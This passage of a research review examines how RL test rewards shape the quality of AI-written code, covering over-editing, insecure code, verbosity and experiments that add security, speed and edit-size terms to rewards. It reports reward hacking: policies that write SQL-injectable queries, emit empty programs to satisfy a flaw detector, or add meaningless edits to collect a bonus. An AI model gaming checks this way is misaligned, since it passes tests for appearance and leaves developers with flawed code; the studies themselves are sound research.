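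Maintainers could reject a passing patch for its quality, but also because it was wrong in a way that weak tests missed, either failing to fix the issue or breaking other code. The rejections therefore don't show that half of the passing patches are badly written. The models also had a harder task than developers ordinarily do, because they couldn't revise a patch after a review. METR suggests that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

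An exact copy of the reference patch earns the highest possible similarity reward, but the maintainers wanted changes to about a third of the reference patches. Many of their objections were probably minor, since they rated about 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

### Security and repeated changes

Tests for a feature rarely include an attack on it. Kadam cites BaxBench, a benchmark in which researchers attacked web back ends written by models and succeeded on around half of the programs that worked correctly. Kadam also ran current models on SusVibes, which uses tasks from real repositories, and found that the leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

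A single patch also can't show how code quality changes as an agent keeps building on it. In SlopCodeBench, another benchmark in Kadam's review, agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs, the code became more verbose and its structure got worse. Overall, it was 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 open-source Python projects and scored 2.0 times as high on the benchmark's measure of structural decay. Telling the agents to write good code improved their initial code but did not slow the decline.

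Studies of real projects have had broadly similar results. GitHub projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor had a temporary increase in development speed and a lasting increase in code complexity and warnings from static analysers (programs that look for defects without running the code). The software company GitClear reports a growing share of copy-pasted code, but Kadam treats such industry data as weaker evidence.

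Over-editing is easier to measure if the smallest possible fix is known. Zhu and colleagues therefore planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions. One function needed only a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and resampling that no test required. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Among models that passed in all five attempts at this function, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

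Their main measure compares the size of the model's edit with the size of the smallest fix:

$$e = d(\text{model's code},\ \text{buggy code}) - d(\text{smallest fix},\ \text{buggy code})$$

Here $d$ is the number of tokens that have to change, divided by the length of the longer version. If a function has 100 tokens and the bug is one wrong token, a model that changes 21 tokens without changing the length has an excess of $0.21 - 0.01 = 0.20$. Three developers compared pairs of working repairs, and in 94.8% of the decided cases most of them found the repair with the lower excess easier to review.

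### Evidence from one company that points the other way

If AI-written code were much worse in practice, companies that rely on it should have to undo more of it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) checked whether this happened at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and by the end the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

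The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature within 7 or 14 days. These results from real work, rather than a benchmark, are good evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The revert rate is a weaker measure of slow decline, because somebody has to notice a problem before reverting it, and people were looking less closely. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. He et al. also estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They caution that their measures don't capture maintainability at all.

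Other results are also reassuring. He et al. cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code others had written with AI help than code written without it. Kadam found that, across 13 current models, the more capable ones write more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code.

### Why these findings don't isolate the reward

METR suggested in 2025 that training on automatically checkable rewards might make models better at passing tests than at the rest of a programmer's work. The reviews are consistent with this but can't show it, because nobody outside the companies that develop the models knows how much of a deployed model's behaviour comes from test rewards. *The Verification Horizon*, from the Qwen team, for example, describes rewards from model-based judges and user feedback as well as tests. The models also learned from large amounts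 of human code, which has its own quality problems.

Kadam points to other possible causes of wordy code, including reward models trained on human preferences, which tend to favour longer answers, and a bias in GRPO that lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. No one has studied how either affects code quality.

When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 points. An instruction can therefore reduce some over-editing, whatever training produced it. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably both use test rewards, so other parts of the training must matter as well.

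Isolating the effect of the reward requires training the same model on the same tasks with different rewards. Several teams have done this for test rewards, though only on single functions and short programs.

### Adding security to a test reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combined tests with a detector that analyses a program without running it:

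$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1 - \alpha)\, r_{\text{tests}}$$

The quality score is 1 if the detector finds no flaw and 0 otherwise, and the test score is the share of tests passed. A program that crashes gets −1. Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes were trained with the test score alone, the quality score alone, and the average of the two.

One set of tasks involves database queries. The typical flaw is SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker can type text that changes the command. A second set contains programming problems, for which the detector is a type checker that reports missing or inconsistent type information. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent:

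| Reward | Database: passes tests | Database: no flaw found | Database: both | Problems: passes tests | Problems: no flaw found | Problems: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| Tests | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| Detector | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| Tests and detector | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

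On the programming problems, training with the test reward didn't fix the type errors, as expected. They were there before training, so the reward didn't cause them. On the database tasks, it reduced the share of programs without a detected flaw from 88.2% to 5.9%, and the two smaller models also ended up below 10%. The policy may have learned to paste text into queries because this is simple and passes the tests, and nothing in the reward discouraged it.

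A drop this large is hard to explain by chance, even with only 85 test tasks. But it may be specific to SQL injection. On a third set with 17 kinds of weakness, the share of programs without a flaw fell only from 39.0% to 34.8%.

Adding the detector barely reduced correctness. The model trained with the combined reward solved one fewer database task than the model trained on tests alone, and both solved the same share of the programming problems. Correctness fell more for the smallest model, whose pass rate on the third set was 58.5% with the combined reward and 73.2% with tests alone.

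The 100% figure needs more caution because the same detector supplied both the reward and the final score. A better check comes from a run in which Yao and colleagues trained the model with security tests instead of the detector. The detector found no flaw in 89.4% of that model's database programs. Writing tests for the weakness therefore removes much of the problem, which supports the view that a test reward misses security flaws only when the tests don't check for them.

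### Adding speed

Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, rewarded fast programs. Each of their tasks comes with a simple baseline program and a faster one by an expert. For a correct program, the main part of the reward is the share of the gap it closes:

$$\frac{T_{\text{baseline}} - T_{\text{candidate}}}{T_{\text{baseline}} - T_{\text{expert}}}$$

The result is clipped to between 0 and 1. A program also gets 0.16 for beating the baseline and 0.10 for matching the expert. If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2, a correct program that takes 6 seconds earns $0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66$. A correct program that is slower than the baseline earns 0.15, and one that runs but gives a wrong answer earns 0.10.

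They trained Qwen3-32B with this reward and with correctness alone, then tested both models on 306 other tasks:

| Reward | Correct | Correct programs no faster than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 50.0% | 36.6% |
| Full reward | 54.6% | 15.0% |

The speed term more than halved the share of slow programs without reducing correctness. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the speed term, because the full reward also gives partial credit to failed programs. Results may also vary a lot between runs. When Jing and colleagues removed any one of three parts of the full reward, correctness fell to about 40%, well below that of the run that rewarded only correctness.

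Under GRPO, the reward can also push the policy away from correct programs. Suppose that in a group of eight programs, six give wrong answers and get a reward of 0.10 each, one is correct but slow and gets 0.15, and one matches the expert and gets 1.26. The mean reward is 0.25, so the slow program gets an advantage of −0.27 although it is one of only two correct programs.

### Adding edit size

Zhu and colleagues gave a repair that fails the tests −0.2 and a working one $0.1 - e$. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores lower than one that doesn't work. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 4,141 functions with planted bugs, with 16 attempts per function, and tested it on kinds of bugs it hadn't seen in training:

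| Reward | Passes tests | Average excess | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

(Complexity here is a score that rises with branches and nesting.)

The edit-size term cut the excess by almost three quarters without lowering the pass rate. However, the tasks favour this term because each bug was planted by changing one or two tokens, so a small edit is usually the right one. That is why rewarding edit size alone worked so well. The model's score on LiveCodeBench hardly changed. On real Java bugs, the number of tokens changed per repair fell from 51.9 to 35.3 after training, but the share of bugs solved also fell, from 7.4% to 7.0%.

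Including complexity in the reward to discourage it led to more added complexity than rewarding correctness alone. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the complexity score is too coarse for small repairs.

A size term also provides a training signal when every attempt in a group passes, but GRPO can then give a one-token difference in size as much weight as the difference between a small edit and a rewrite.

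*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) uses functions from real Rust projects and multiplies a score for building and passing the tests by a score that falls as the edit grows. This halved the size of the edits by Olmo3 7B, a small open model, and raised its pass rate except on code that the model had written itself.

These results suggest that a well-chosen quality term can be added to the reward with little loss of correctness. None of the experiments measured resolve rates on tasks like those in SWE-bench, so it is unknown whether this holds for an agent working on a whole repository.

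### How policies game the added terms

In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded only the vulnerability detector's verdict, and the model learned to produce empty programs and comments, which contain no flaws. To prevent this when no tests are available, *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes a reward that discourages large differences in length between each program and one that the model wrote before training.

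Adding the two scores, as Yao and colleagues do, leaves some of this incentive in place. With equal weights, a correct program with a flaw earns 0.5, and so does a flawless program that runs but fails every test. Multiplying the scores avoids this. Masud and colleagues similarly recommend counting preferences about style or reasoning only once the code passes its tests.

A condition of this kind helps only if it is hard to game. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to suggest several related edits at once. The developers added a bonus of 0.05 to 0.1 for answers with several edits, but only if a language model rated the answer at least 0.7 for quality. The policy learned to add meaningless edits such as trivial comments, and the experiment led the developers to favour removing the bonus.

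A quality term can also have no effect. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) bases 40% of the reward on a security scan, but every program in its pilot evaluation passed the scan. If every program in a GRPO group passes, the scan does not affect the update.

A reward term may improve only the metric it rewards, even if nobody games it. Kadam compared ten techniques on four models, giving each the same number of model calls. One simple technique was to sample several programs and keep the one ranked first, using a ranking based partly on analyser warnings. The training methods beat it only on the warnings that their own analysers count. Only 70 of the 628 studies that Kadam reviewed measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve, so few studies would detect this problem.
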